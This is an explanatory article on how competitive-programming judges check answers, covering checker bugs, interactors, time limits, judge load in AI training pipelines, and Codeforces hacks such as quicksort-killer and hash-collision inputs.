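When a problem asks for an optimal solution, the checker needs the jury's answer because it can rarely compute the optimal value itself.

Zlobober uses the example of finding the heaviest route between two points in a network without visiting any point twice. In his sample, the links are 1–2 with weight 4, 2–4 with weight 2, 1–4 with weight 4, 1–3 with weight 5 and 3–4 with weight 3, and the route must go from 1 to 4. Of the three possible routes, the direct one weighs 4, the one through 2 weighs 6 and the one through 3 weighs 8.

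The checker handles validity and value separately. To test validity, it confirms that the route starts at 1, ends at 4, repeats no point and uses only links that exist. It then adds up the weights. One function does this for both the jury's route and the contestant's, and the checker compares the two totals:

| Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The contestant's route is invalid | Wrong answer |
| The contestant's route is valid but weighs less than the jury's | Wrong answer |
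| The two routes weigh the same | Accepted |
| The contestant's route is valid and weighs more | Fail |

Zlobober includes a deliberately bad checker to show why the last row matters. It rejects every total different from the jury's. If the jury's program has a bug and stores the route of weight 6, this checker gives "wrong answer" to everyone who finds the route of weight 8.

Accepting the better route would be unsafe too. If the jury's answer is wrong, the judge has probably already accepted programs that print the route of weight 6, and the organisers must judge them again. But the jury may be right and the checker may have a bug. For example, a checker without the repetition test would allow the route 1 3 1 3 4, which weighs 18 and appears to beat the jury's. Someone has to look at the case to find out which program is wrong.

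The same approach works when a contestant must print "NO" or a "YES" followed by a proof. Suppose the rules in the task-ordering problem could contain a cycle, and the contestant must print a valid order or "NO" if none exists. If the contestant prints a valid order and the jury's answer is "NO", the checker reports a jury error. If the contestant prints "NO" and the jury has a valid order, the contestant is wrong. If both print "NO", the checker accepts the answer but has to trust the jury, because a "NO" includes no proof to verify.

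During training, nobody is watching for warnings that a stored answer looks wrong. The checkers in ScaleBox cannot give such warnings, because they return only "valid" or "invalid". A system that recorded a third result for these cases could leave the problem out of the training update until someone had examined it.

### Typical faults in checkers

Some checkers use the sizes a contestant prints without checking them. Zlobober warns about code that reads the length of a list and then reads that many numbers. If the length is −5, the code reads no numbers, as it would for an empty list.

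Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number of rules to remove so that no cycle remains, followed by a list of those rules. If the input has no cycle, the right answer is 0. If a contestant prints −5 and lists no rules, a checker that only tests that the remaining rules contain no cycle and that the number is no larger than the jury's would accept the output. A checker that also looks for answers better than the jury's would wrongly report that the jury's answer is not optimal. In testlib, reading the number with `ouf.readInt(0, m)` instead of `ouf.readInt()`, where `m` is the number of rules, prevents both mistakes by rejecting −5 as out of range.

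A checker can also crash if it uses a number from the output as an array index, because a value such as −42 can make it read outside the array. Zlobober expects there will always be a contestant who prints such a value.

A checker must also calculate totals itself. If the route problem asked for the weight as well as the route, a program could print the best weight, 8, followed by the route 1 4, which weighs only 4. Comparing the printed weight with the jury's would not catch this.

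Decimal answers bring a subtler fault. A program that divides zero by zero gets a special value called "not a number", which it usually prints as `nan`. In floating-point arithmetic, any test of whether this value is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. A checker might therefore contain this line:

```
if abs(printed - expected) > 0.000001: reject()
```

A checker that rejects an output only if its difference from the expected answer is more than 0.000001 will accept `nan`, because that comparison is false for `nan`. A program that printed `nan` for every input would then be judged correct. A safer checker accepts an output only if the difference is at most 0.000001. Testlib rejects `nan` on reading it, but Python's `float` function converts the text without an error, so a checker written in Python needs its own test for `nan`.

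Many faulty checkers contain a hidden requirement that the answer match the jury's. In the route problem, suppose the direct link from 1 to 4 weighed 8 instead of 4. The routes 1 4 and 1 3 4 would then be equally good, but a checker that also compared the number of points with the jury's route would reject one of them. Running the reference solution can't expose this fault, because the checker always accepts the jury's route. To find it, the organisers need a second correct program that prints a different route.

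Mistakes can also happen at the interface between the checker and the judging system. In ScaleBox, `answer.txt` holds the contestant's output, but in testlib's terminology the "answer" is the jury's. If someone adapts a checker and mixes up the two files, a simple checker that is meant to ignore the jury's answer will check it instead of the contestant's output, and so accept every submission.

ScaleBox's sample checker is a Python program that returns 0 for a valid output and 1 for an invalid one. Python also returns 1 when a program crashes, so if the checker crashes while reading a correct output with an extra blank line, the judge records a wrong answer. Kattis avoids this risk by using the unusual exit codes 42 and 43.

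A testlib checker can have the opposite fault, because exit code 0 means "accepted" and is also what a program returns when it ends normally. If the author forgot the last line, the checker would accept every output that reached that point. Mirzayanov therefore added a guard that catches checkers that end without giving a verdict.

### Interactors

An interactor judges a submission while it is still running, in four steps:

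1. The judge starts the submission and the interactor, and connects the output of each to the input of the other.
2. The interactor reads the test file, which the submission can't see.
3. The submission prints a query. The interactor checks that the query is legal and within the allowed number, and sends a reply. This repeats until the submission prints its final answer.
4. The interactor gives the verdict or, in testlib, can write a record of the result for a checker to judge.

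In the guessing game, suppose the number lies between 1 and 100, a program may make seven guesses, and the test file contains the number 3. A bad program that guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on would pass this test.

An adaptive interactor keeps track of the range of numbers that fit all its replies so far, instead of fixing one number in advance. It answers each guess in the way that leaves more numbers in the range. The bad program gets the reply "higher" every time and uses its last guess on 7, with 93 numbers still possible. A program that halves the range might guess 50, 75, 88, 94, 97, 99 and 100. The last guess is right because no other number remains. Adaptive replies are fair as long as at least one number fits all of them.

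Communication between a submission and the interactor can also fail. Most programs collect their output in a buffer and send it in larger pieces. If a submission doesn't force its query out of the buffer, it waits for a reply while the interactor waits for the query, until the judge stops them. A submission can also crash mid-exchange. For this case, testlib has an optional exit code for output that ends unexpectedly, which Mirzayanov recommends for interactors.

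Some problems don't fit either kind of judge. A reader of Zlobober's tutorial asked how to judge a problem in which the contestant's program must encode a message and later decode it. If one run does both, the program can keep the original message in memory and ignore the encoded text. So the judge has to run the program twice and pass only the encoded text to the second run. Another reader replied that neither testlib nor Codeforces supported this at the time.

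A list of stored inputs and outputs can't represent an interactive problem. DeepMind didn't treat such problems separately in CodeContests, and the AlphaCode paper warns that this could produce both false negatives and false positives. Correct programs fail because they receive no replies. In a guessing problem, if the stored input contains the hidden number, a program that reads the number and prints it will pass. The researchers found no such false positives among the programs they checked, and interactive problems are much rarer than problems with several right answers.

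### How many problems need a checker

DeepMind's researchers had no checkers for CodeContests, so they used human solutions to identify the problems that need one. They classified a problem as having several right answers if, on any test, the correct human solutions printed at least five different outputs, or if at least two outputs each came from more than one solution. The second condition covers problems that programmers tend to solve in one of two ways. In the small task-ordering example, the counting method prints "1 2 3 4" and a depth-first search prints "2 1 3 4". Requiring more than one solution for each output prevents a single buggy program from meeting this condition.

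About a quarter of the 117 validation problems met these conditions. DeepMind still accepted only the output that most human solutions printed, and acknowledged that this can underestimate the model's performance.

The researchers also considered accepting any output that some human solution had printed. This rejected fewer correct programs but led to "significantly increased false positives", though the paper gives no figure. If even one human solution prints a wrong output, the judge will accept that output from any program. The validation problems average about 255 correct human solutions each. If each solution has an independent 1% chance of printing a wrong output on a given test, there is a 92% chance that at least one does. In a yes-or-no problem, the judge would then accept both answers, and the test would catch no wrong answers.

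The method also doesn't help much when a problem has many valid answers. Even if 255 solutions to the problem of ordering ten unrelated tasks all printed different orders, they would cover only 0.007% of the 3,628,800 valid orders.

Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, an open language model from Alibaba, the statements of 34,757 Python problems from PrimeIntellect's collection and asked whether each problem allowed several answers or a numerical tolerance. The model judged that 14.57% did, or about 5,060 problems. Of these, 78.26% allowed several outputs and 21.74% needed a tolerance.

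They also report that exact match rejected 59.01% of the reference solutions. The paper's introduction applies this figure to the problems that need a checker, which gives about 3,000 failures, or 8.6% of the collection. A later passage could be read as applying it to the whole collection, but that reading is much less plausible because it would mean more than 20,000 failures, at least 15,000 of them on problems that the model said need no checker.

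The training set in the same paper, which has about 26,000 problems, each with a reference solution and at least five tests, supports the first reading. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, classified 2,800 of the problems as needing a checker. For 1,200 of these, or 43%, the reference solution failed exact match but passed a machine-written checker. This share is probably lower than the one in the larger survey partly because a checker had to confirm each of these solutions, while some failures in the survey may have other causes, such as wrong stored outputs.

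Even so, the 59% figure may understate how often exact match rejects correct programs on these problems, because a reference solution that produced the stored answers always passes that check.

### Why the estimates differ

Wang and colleagues' estimate for Codeforces and He and colleagues' 25.4% are close to the AlphaCode figure. ScaleBox's 14.57% is much lower, which may be partly because the studies differ in several ways.

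All of AlphaCode's validation problems come from Codeforces, where contestants often have to construct an object of their choice. PrimeIntellect's collection also includes problems from practice sites, taken from APPS, and earlier filters may have removed some problems with several correct answers.

A language model that reads the statement relies on phrases such as "print any of them", an example from ScaleBox's instructions to the model, so it can miss a problem that allows several answers without saying so. Comparing human solutions can find such problems, but a shared bug or an invalid input can make a problem with one right answer appear to have several.

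Tolerances make the comparison harder. The ScaleBox figure includes problems that need a numerical tolerance, but the AlphaCode figure may leave them out, because DeepMind's judging code handles tolerances with its general rule. In that case, the matching ScaleBox figure is the share of problems with several valid outputs, which is 11.4% of all problems. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because with 117 validation problems the AlphaCode figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 33%.

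In the ScaleBox survey, 3.2% of problems need only a tolerance, which a ready-made checker can handle. Most of the remaining 11.4% need their own checkers. Writing thousands of these by hand would take a lot of work, so Zheng and colleagues had language models write them.

### What benchmarks lose by leaving these problems out

Benchmark builders can avoid this difficulty by excluding problems that need a special judge. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, did this for TestCase-Eval, which measures how well language models write inputs that expose wrong programs. They started from Codeforces problems published in 2024 and removed those that need a special judge, because having several valid outputs often makes evaluation unreliable. They then ran ten correct human solutions on each remaining problem and kept it only if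 all ten printed the same outputs. Finally, they kept only problems with many wrong submissions, which left 500.

The ten solutions can catch some, but not all, of the problems that the first filter missed. If 95% of correct programs print the same valid output on an input and the rest print a different valid output, ten programs will all agree about 60% of the time. The problem may then stay in the benchmark with a judge that rejects one correct program in 20.

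More importantly, the exclusion means that TestCase-Eval's scores don't measure how well a model finds inputs that expose wrong programs when a problem has many right answers. In a problem with one right answer, an input exposes a wrong program if the program's output differs from the correct one. In the task-ordering problem, a wrong program can print a different order from the reference solution and still be right on that input. Exposing it requires an input for which the program prints an order that breaks a rule.

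The same gap affects benchmarks of programming ability, such as LiveCodeBench. Two models may score equally on problems with one correct answer but differ greatly in how well they construct a valid schedule, network or arrangement. The voting in rStar-Coder also tends to discard problems with several correct answers.

Contest authors can avoid a checker by asking for one particular answer, such as the valid order that puts the smallest possible task number first at every step. This makes exact match fair, but it changes the problem, because the program must choose the lowest-numbered available task at every step and a simple queue is no longer enough. Dataset builders who changed an old problem in this way would also lose most of its human solutions, because programs written for the original statement would print other valid orders.

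## How is a program that is too slow told from one that is fast enough?

A time limit catches programs that are too slow, but only if some of the tests are large. The checker checks only a program's output, not its running time.

### What the limits in the statement imply

Contestants read the time limit together with the largest input the statement allows. A C++ program carries out very roughly a billion simple steps per second. The table shows how long two methods would take at that speed. One needs about n log₂ n steps, as sorting does, and the other is quadratic, needing about n².

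| n | n log₂ n steps | n² steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 (0.00001 seconds) | 1 million (0.001 seconds) |
| 20,000 | 290,000 (0.0003 seconds) | 400 million (0.4 seconds) |
| 200,000 | 3.5 million (0.004 seconds) | 40 billion (40 seconds) |

With a limit of 2 seconds, the quadratic method in C++ passes every test with n up to about 45,000. Python is perhaps 50 times slower in simple loops, so the method fails there from about n = 6,300. A set of medium-sized tests can therefore reject a slow method in Python and accept it in C++.

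Contestants also use this arithmetic to infer the intended method from the input limits. If the statement limits n to 20, a program can try all 1,048,576 subsets of the input. If the limit is 5,000, a quadratic method needs only 25 million steps and is probably the intended solution. If it is 200,000, contestants look for something faster. A dataset that keeps the statement but has only small tests in effect replaces the problem with an easier one.

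The same goes for memory. A table with a 4-byte number for every pair of tasks takes 4 megabytes for 1,000 tasks and 160 gigabytes for 200,000.

Step counts are only a rough guide to running time. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* includes a Python program that AlphaCode wrote for the problem *Backspace*, which has a limit of 2 seconds and up to 200,000 letters of input. The program repeatedly removes the first element of a list, and each time Python moves every remaining element forward one place. For two identical strings of 100,000 letters, that adds up to 10 billion moves. A Python loop would need several minutes for this, but Python moves the elements as a single block of memory, so the run would probably take a few seconds. The verdict could therefore depend on the machine.

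### Choosing the time limit

Organisers choose the time limit by timing their own solutions on the largest tests. At its Latin American regional contests, ICPC has the judges solve every problem beforehand in at least two of three language groups (C and C++, Java and Kotlin, Python) and calculates the limits from the running times. The judges can therefore skip Python, in which case nobody has confirmed that a Python program can pass.

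The limit also needs slack because a contestant's correct program may be less efficient than the judges'. A 2023 draft of the package format by Kattis defines two factors, `ac_to_time_limit` (2.0 by default) and `time_limit_to_tle` (1.5 by default), where "AC" means accepted and "TLE" means time limit exceeded. Judging by their names, the limit should be at least twice the time of the slowest accepted solution, and the fastest solution that is meant to fail should need at least 1.5 times the limit. According to Kattis, version 2025-09 changed how problem authors specify these factors and also lets them set a time limit directly.

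Suppose the authors of the task-ordering problem measure these times on their largest tests:

| Solution | Longest running time |
|---|---|
| Counting method in C++ | 0.1 seconds |
| Counting method in Java | 0.4 seconds |
| Counting method in Python | 0.7 seconds |
| Program that rereads all rules, in C++ | 40 seconds |

Twice the slowest accepted time is 1.4 seconds, which the problem setters might round up to a limit of 2 seconds. The slow program must then take at least 3 seconds. It takes 40, so the limit leaves enough margin both for the accepted programs to pass and for the slow one to fail. If the slow program took 2.5 seconds, it would still fail, but it could pass on a slightly faster machine.

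The two factors multiply to three, so the fastest solution that should fail must take at least three times as long as the slowest accepted one. If the gap is smaller, no time limit satisfies both conditions. The problem setters can then enlarge the inputs, stop supporting the slowest language or accept the slower method. Enlarging the inputs can hurt contestants whose correct algorithm is only a little slower than the intended one, as Forišek found in *Artemis*.

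The resulting limits vary a lot between problems. In ICPC's *Time Limits for the Contest Session* (2024), which covers that year's Latin American regionals, nine of the twelve problems have a limit of 0.5 seconds per test. The other three have limits of 1, 1.5 and 5.5 seconds.

### Inputs that make a slow method slow

A large input isn't always enough. Many slow methods are slow only on inputs with a particular structure, and random inputs rarely have it. Here is another correct program for the task-ordering problem:

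```
level = [0] * (n + 1)
changed = True
while changed:
    changed = False
    for a, b in rules:
        if level[b] < level[a] + 1:
            level[b] = level[a] + 1
            changed = True
order = sorted(range(1, n + 1), key=lambda t: level[t])
```

The program gives each task a level and goes through the list of rules again and again, raising the level of B whenever it isn't above that of A. When a full pass changes nothing, it sorts the tasks by level. The running time depends on the number of passes, which depends on the order of the rules in the file. The table shows this for inputs with 200,000 tasks and about as many rules:

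| Input | Passes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, rules listed from first to last | 2 | 400,000 |
| Random rules | about a dozen at most | about 2.5 million |
| One chain, rules listed in random order | about 100,000 | about 20 billion |
| One chain, rules listed from last to first | 200,000 | 40 billion |

In the first row, one pass sets every level correctly and a second confirms them. In the last row, the program reads the rule about the end of the chain before it has any information about the start, so each pass finishes only one more task. Random rules don't slow the program much because their longest chain usually has only about ten rules.

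The organisers' four tests contained a chain and random rules. If the generator writes the chain from first to last, this program passes all four in any fast language. The organisers can fix this by adding a generator parameter that shuffles the rules, but only if they think of this method or a tester tries it.

Language models can also look for such inputs. Zhou and colleagues have a model build inputs whose structure makes particular slow algorithms do as much work as possible, although leaving these inputs out lowered agreement with official verdicts only from 98.7% to 98.6%. The best-known examples of such inputs defeat specific library routines or hash functions.

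A model that only reads a program can easily misjudge its speed. For example, a program might go through every number i up to N and, for each one, visit all multiples of i up to N. The two nested loops look quadratic, but the number of steps is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lfloor \frac{N}{i} \right\rfloor$$

which is only about 2.5 million for N = 200,000. The agent in *CodeHacker* therefore writes a short Python script to compute the worst-case number of steps before it claims that a submission is too slow. It tests its ideas about a program on tiny inputs and then writes a generator to produce a full-size one. Its developers still list time and memory failures among the flaws that are hard for it to find.

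Inputs can also be too large if the validator doesn't enforce a limit. *CodeHacker* describes such a validator in CodeContests+ for *Party*, a Codeforces problem with up to 2,000 people and at most 100,000 pairs of friends. The validator allows all of the nearly 2 million possible pairs, so a correct program that takes 0.3 seconds at the stated limit could need 6 seconds.

### How many accepted programs were too slow

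When DeepMind's researchers read 50 accepted programs per set of tests for *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, they also noted which of the correct ones were too slow. Subtracting the share of wrong programs from the share that was either wrong or too slow gives the middle column:

| Tests | Wrong | Correct but too slow | Correct and fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, scraped tests only | 62% | 26% | 12% |
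| CodeContests, with mutated tests | 4% | 42% | 54% |
| APPS | 60% | 10% | 30% |

With the mutated tests, the share of correct programs that were too slow fell from 68% (13 of 19) to 44% (21 of 48), though with so few programs, part of that drop may be chance. The share among all accepted programs rose because the mutated tests removed most of the wrong ones.

For CodeContests, the researchers enforced the problems' time and memory limits, but the scraped and mutated inputs were too short to make these programs exceed those limits.

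APPS has fewer slow programs, but that doesn't mean its tests are better. Its problems are less complex, and the model wrote only 10,000 programs per problem, compared with a million for CodeContests. The more programs a model writes, the more likely one is to pass without being a proper solution.

These figures also affect AlphaCode's main result, that its best model solved 34.2% of the held-out problems with ten submissions each. If 46% of those successes were wrong or too slow, the true rate would be about 18%. That is probably too low, because a larger model may choose fast methods more often, and for some problems another of the ten submissions may have been fast. The researchers' separate test on the Codeforces website was not affected, because the official judge has the long tests.

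The measurement dates from 2022, and today's models are far stronger. But a model trained on short tests gets the same reward for a slow program as for a fast one, so the training doesn't discourage slow methods.

### Other machines and other languages

A time limit applies only to the machine and languages the organisers used to set it. Training runs use other machines, and the original limit is often missing, as in APPS and LiveCodeBench. Builders can then set one timeout for every problem. If a problem had a limit of 0.5 seconds and the training judge allows 10 seconds, a quadratic C++ program can handle inputs of size up to 100,000 instead of about 22,000.

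Full-size tests make up for much of the imprecision in a time limit. At n = 200,000, a quadratic method takes about 11,000 times as many steps as the intended n log n method, so it fails whether the limit is 0.5 seconds or 10. An exact limit matters mainly when the slow method is close in speed to the intended one. An n√n method needs about 89 million steps at that size, which takes less than a tenth of a second at a billion steps per second, so no practical limit would separate it from the intended method.

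Time limits chosen for C++ can reject Python programs that use a correct method. If a C++ solution takes 0.2 seconds and the limit is 1 second, the same method in Python might take 10 seconds. AlphaCode wrote half of its programs in Python and half in C++, and the researchers noted that some harder problems can only be solved in a faster language. A model that writes only Python gets no reward on such problems.

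Allowing Python ten times as long is fairly safe if the tests are large. On 200,000 elements, a quadratic Python loop would need more than half an hour, so it would still fail. With small tests, the extra time lets more slow programs pass.

Long timeouts also use more computing time, because a program that never ends runs until the time limit. A judge that runs tests one by one can stop at the first timeout, but one that starts 100 tests at once may run all 100 to the limit unless it cancels the others.

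Compiler settings can change a verdict. *CodeHacker* copies the four C++ configurations of Codeforces, which runs on Windows, to avoid false "time limit exceeded" and "runtime error" verdicts. Two of the configurations produce 32-bit programs, which need several instructions for arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, so they can run at a different speed from 64-bit versions of the same code.

All four configurations reserve 256 megabytes for nested function calls, while the usual Linux default is 8 megabytes. A depth-first search through a chain of 200,000 tasks may need about 100 bytes per call, or 20 megabytes in total. A correct program that passes on Codeforces can therefore crash on a Linux machine with default settings.

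The configurations also define a name, `ONLINE_JUDGE`, that programs can check for. Many contestants write code that reads from a file on their own computer unless this name is defined. Without it, such a program tries to open a file that isn't there and fails every test.

A rebuilt judge can use the original compilers and still run programs at a different speed, because its processor is different. A submission that took 2.1 seconds under a 2-second limit years ago, and was therefore labeled "incorrect", would pass on a machine that is 10% faster. Researchers who test the rebuilt judge on old submissions would count this as a false positive, even if the tests are perfect.

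### Crowded machines

A slow program can pass on faster hardware, and a correct one can time out when the machine is busy. During training, a model may submit thousands of programs at once, and operators want to keep every processor core busy. If the Python solution from the earlier table, which takes 0.7 seconds on its own, shares a core equally with two other programs, it takes 2.1 seconds and misses the 2-second limit. It might pass if the judge ran it again a minute later.

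Even rare slowdowns can cause many correct programs to fail, because a program must pass every test. If 20 of a problem's tests are full-size and each has an independent 1% chance of a slowdown that causes a timeout, 18% of correct programs will fail. In practice, slowdowns tend to happen at the same time, when the machine is busy. Fewer programs would then fail overall, but many programs for the same problem could fail at once.

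A judge can reduce the effect by measuring processor time, which counts only while the program is computing, instead of wall-clock time, which is the total time elapsed. This doesn't remove the effect entirely, because programs on neighbouring cores still compete for memory. The judge also needs a wall-clock limit, since a program that waits forever for input uses almost no processor time.

Contest organisers mostly avoid making programs share a processor. According to ICPC's *Technical Notes* (2025), the system for its North America Championship ties each program to a single processor, which also prevents a program from saving time by splitting its work among several cores.

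Wang and colleagues reserve processor cores for running submitted programs in the judging service they built for CodeContests+. The service divides 25,000 cores between two kinds of isolated environment. The 2,000 judging environments, with four cores each, receive the submissions, pass them on with the test inputs and run the checkers. The 8,500 execution environments, with two cores each, run the submitted programs. An execution environment handles one program on one test input at a time, and nothing else may use its cores. The judging environments can share cores because a slow checker delays the verdict without changing it.

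Wang and colleagues also produce all the tests beforehand and copy them to the judging environments, so generators don't compete with submissions for processor time. They write that the reserved cores ensure "consistent performance" but don't give a figure for the variation that remains. The two cores make the service slightly more lenient than a judge that allows only one, since a program with several threads can use both.

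Reserving cores limits the service to 8,500 programs at a time. To evaluate the datasets, Wang and colleagues needed more than 300 million runs, or about 35,000 per execution environment. At an average of half a second per run, that would take about five hours. Running two programs in each environment might nearly halve the time, but the programs would slow each other down. Wang and colleagues say that judging during training takes about as much computing as updating the model, so there is a strong incentive to run more programs per core.

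ScaleBox, by Zheng and colleagues, sets wall-clock limits on compiling, on each test and on the whole session. The session limit can cause the judge to reject a program that passes every test. For example, a program that takes 0.7 seconds on each of 100 tests needs 70 seconds if the tests run one after another, which exceeds a 60-second session limit. ScaleBox runs the tests of one program in parallel, and with 16 tests at a time, the same program would finish in about 5 seconds if the cores are free.

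On one machine with 64 cores, ScaleBox judged 39.3 programs per second, compared with 24.7 for the judging code of verl, a widely used training framework, and 14.9 for SandboxFusion, the open-source system ScaleBox builds on. ScaleBox reached 62.1 on three machines. A fast system can still fail some correct programs because it runs too many at once.

Operators can measure such failures directly by repeatedly running the reference solutions while the machines are as busy as in training and counting the timeouts. Since these solutions passed on lightly loaded machines, the hardware causes nearly every new timeout.

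A precaution that takes less compute is to repeat only the runs that time out, on an idle core. If a second timeout is as unlikely as the first and independent of it, the chance of failing a correct program on the 20 full-size tests falls from 18% to about 0.2%. The two timeouts may not be independent if the second run starts immediately, because the machine may still be crowded, so the judge should wait or use a different machine.

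## What do tests aimed at particular wrong programs add?

Problem authors write most of their tests before anyone submits a program, so they have to guess which mistakes people will make. Someone who can read a wrong program can build an input that breaks it. Codeforces calls such an input a hack and rewards contestants for finding one.

### Hacking on Codeforces

During a round, Codeforces judges programs on a small set of tests called pretests. Contestants whose program passes may lock the problem, which means giving up the right to submit another program for it. In return, under the rules published by MikeMirzayanov, they may read the programs of the others in their room, a random group of about 40 people. A hack then takes four steps:

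1. The hacker types an input or submits a generator that prints one.
2. The validator checks the input. If it breaks a constraint, Codeforces ignores the attempt.
3. The reference solution produces the expected output, and the judge runs the target program on the input.
4. If the target fails, the hacker gains 100 points and the target's author loses the points for that problem. If it passes, the hacker loses 50 points.

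With these stakes, an attempt pays off on average if its chance of success is above one third.

One target could be the task-ordering program from the previous section that loops over the rules until nothing changes. It passed all four of the organisers' tests, but a hacker who reads the code could submit a generator that prints a long chain with the rules listed from last to first.

According to a guide by the Codeforces user qwexd, rounds for less experienced contestants have a 12-hour phase after the contest in which anyone can hack any program, though hacks earn no points. Codeforces then reruns all submissions with the new tests, so a hack aimed at one program can also catch others with the same mistake.

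In a later post, MikeMirzayanov introduced "uphacking", which lets highly rated contestants hack programs for a week after almost any round. The system automatically adds successful hacks to the problem's tests. A hacked practice submission has its verdict changed to "hacked", but a contest submission keeps its old verdict. One commenter resubmitted a program that had been accepted in a contest and got "wrong answer".

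Datasets that copy verdicts from Codeforces can contain programs labelled "accepted" that Codeforces would now reject. If a rebuilt judge rejects such a program, an evaluation against these labels counts the rejection as a false negative, even though the judge is right.

### Inputs that make a sort quadratic

Quicksort picks one element, the pivot, moves smaller elements before it and larger ones after it, and sorts both parts the same way. If the pivots land near the middle, sorting n numbers takes about n log₂ n comparisons. If each pivot is almost the smallest element left, each round removes only one or two elements, and the number of comparisons grows with n².

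A program that always uses the first element as its pivot is slow on sorted input. A common remedy is to use the median of the first, middle and last elements. Programming Praxis' *A Median-Of-Three Killer Sequence* (2016) gives an input of 20 numbers, due to David Musser, that defeats the remedy. Its first half interleaves 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 with 11, 13, 15, 17, 19, so it begins 1, 11, 3, 13. Its second half lists the even numbers from 2 to 20. These are the first four rounds:

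| Round | Elements left | First, middle, last | Pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1, 2, 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 3, 4, 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 5, 6, 20 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 7, 8, 20 | 8 |

Each round compares the pivot with every element left but removes only two of them. This continues until about half of the elements are gone. With 200,000 numbers, removing that half alone takes about 7.5 billion comparisons, whereas a normal sort takes about 3.5 million in total.

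*A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) shows how to make almost any quicksort produce its own worst input. A general-purpose sorting routine orders items only by calling a comparison function, so McIlroy supplied one that assigns the items' numbers during the sort. Every item starts without a number and counts as larger than any item that has one. When the routine compares two unnumbered items, the function gives one of them the next number, counting up from 0, choosing the likely pivot where possible. The pivot therefore ends up smaller than almost everything else. When the sort finishes, these numbers form an ordinary input, and a routine with a fixed pivot rule will be just as slow on it again.

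A comment in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test program based on McIlroy's, lists how many comparisons the method forced for 4,096 items:

| Sorting method | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Heapsort | 48,233 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 |
| Quicksort with a random pivot | 8,388,649 |

The random pivot did worst, with about n²/2 comparisons, because the function set its answers while the sort was running. A hacker must fix the input before the target starts and draws new random pivots, so a random pivot is a good defence against hacks. Introsort, the usual method behind C++'s standard sort, is also safe because it switches from quicksort to heapsort after too many lopsided rounds. The vulnerable programs use a fixed pivot rule and have no such fallback. research!rsc's *Killing Quicksort* (2008) notes that most quicksorts were entirely deterministic.

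### Inputs that fill one bucket of a hash table

A hash table divides its keys among buckets, so finding a key means searching only one bucket. C++'s `unordered_map` picks the bucket for a whole number by taking its remainder after division by a prime from a fixed list. As the table grows, it uses larger primes.

In a Codeforces tutorial, neal traced this rule through the source code of gcc, a widely used compiler, and found a prime that the table's bucket count reaches in each version. The prime is 126,271 for gcc 6 and earlier, and 107,897 for gcc 7 and later. Multiples of that prime all leave remainder 0, so they share one bucket. Once a bucket holds 50,000 keys, adding 50,000 more takes about 3.75 billion comparisons. The validator limits this attack. If the statement allows numbers only up to a billion, the test can use just 9,268 multiples of 107,897.

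Adding the same random number to every key doesn't help, because keys that shared a bucket before still share one afterwards. The random number and the key have to go through a function that scrambles their bits together. A reader suggested changing the table's settings instead. With those settings, the two original primes took less than 0.05 seconds each, but neal answered with another prime, 1,056,323, which took 1.149 seconds.

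Such a hack also depends on the compiler. A program that failed on multiples of 126,271 under gcc 6 may pass the same test under gcc 7. If a dataset keeps the test and the old verdict but uses the newer compiler, that pass will count as a false positive, although the program is fast enough there.

### Collisions between strings

Forišek's example of a wrong program that would almost certainly pass compared numerical fingerprints of texts instead of their letters. The usual fingerprint of a string with letters $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_{L-1}$, written as numbers, is

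$$h(s) = \left(s_0 + s_1 q + s_2 q^2 + \dots + s_{L-1} q^{L-1}\right) \bmod p$$

where $q$ is the base and $p$ the modulus. With letters numbered from 1 to 26, $q = 31$ and $p = 101$, the strings "aaa" and "sbb" both have the fingerprint 84. A program that searches for "aaa" in the text "sbb" would report one occurrence instead of none.

Programmers usually take a much larger modulus, such as 1,000,000,007, so that an accidental match between two given strings is very unlikely. A hacker needs only some pair that matches, and among $k$ random strings there are about $k^2/2$ pairs. The chance that at least one pair matches is therefore about

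$$1 - e^{-k^2/(2p)}$$

This reaches one half when $k = \sqrt{2p \ln 2} \approx 1.18\sqrt{p}$, which is about 37,000 for this modulus. An ordinary computer can generate that many strings and compare their fingerprints almost instantly. Seven-letter strings are long enough, since there are 8 billion of them.

The hacker can do this search in advance only if the program's base and modulus are fixed, because then the matching pair breaks the program every time it runs. *On the mathematics behind rolling hashes and anti-hash tests* (dacin21, 2018) covers how to break badly chosen values and how to choose better ones.

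The hacker can also break a solution that checks two fingerprints with different moduli near a billion. Searching directly for a pair that matches under both would take more than a billion strings, so the hacker attacks the moduli one at a time. The first search finds two strings, S and T, that match under the first modulus. Any two texts with the same number of blocks, where each block is S or T, then also match under it. The hacker generates about 37,000 such texts of about 20 blocks each and looks for a pair that also matches under the second modulus.

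Choosing the base at random when the program starts prevents this preparation. Two different strings of length $n$ have the same fingerprint only if the difference of their formulas is zero for the chosen $q$. That difference is a polynomial in $q$ of degree at most $n-1$, so it has at most $n-1$ roots modulo a prime. Whichever two strings the hacker submits, at most $n-1$ of the $p$ possible bases fail, which is about one in 10,000 for strings of 100,000 letters.

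The guarantee covers only one comparison. If a program counts 200,000 different strings by storing their fingerprints in a set, about 20 of the 20 billion pairs will match by accident, even with a random base. An ordinary large random test therefore catches this program without a hacker. Using two fingerprints per string, with independent random bases, avoids the problem.

A random base is also useless with the modulus 2⁶⁴, which programmers use because 64-bit arithmetic produces it automatically on overflow. Zlobober published a string that breaks it whatever the base, and aimed it at an accepted program by the contestant Petr. Position $i$ holds an A if the binary form of $i$ has an even number of ones, and otherwise a B. The string begins ABBABAAB, and its partner has the two letters swapped. For 2,048 letters, the difference between the two fingerprints is, apart from its sign,

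$$(q-1)(q^2-1)(q^4-1)\cdots(q^{1024}-1)$$

For an odd base, the first factor is divisible by 2, the second by 4, the third by 8, and so on up to 2¹¹. The product is divisible by 2⁶⁶, so the difference is zero modulo 2⁶⁴. An even base is weaker because every power from $q^{64}$ upwards is zero, so letters after the first 64 do not affect the fingerprint.

### A collection of real hacks

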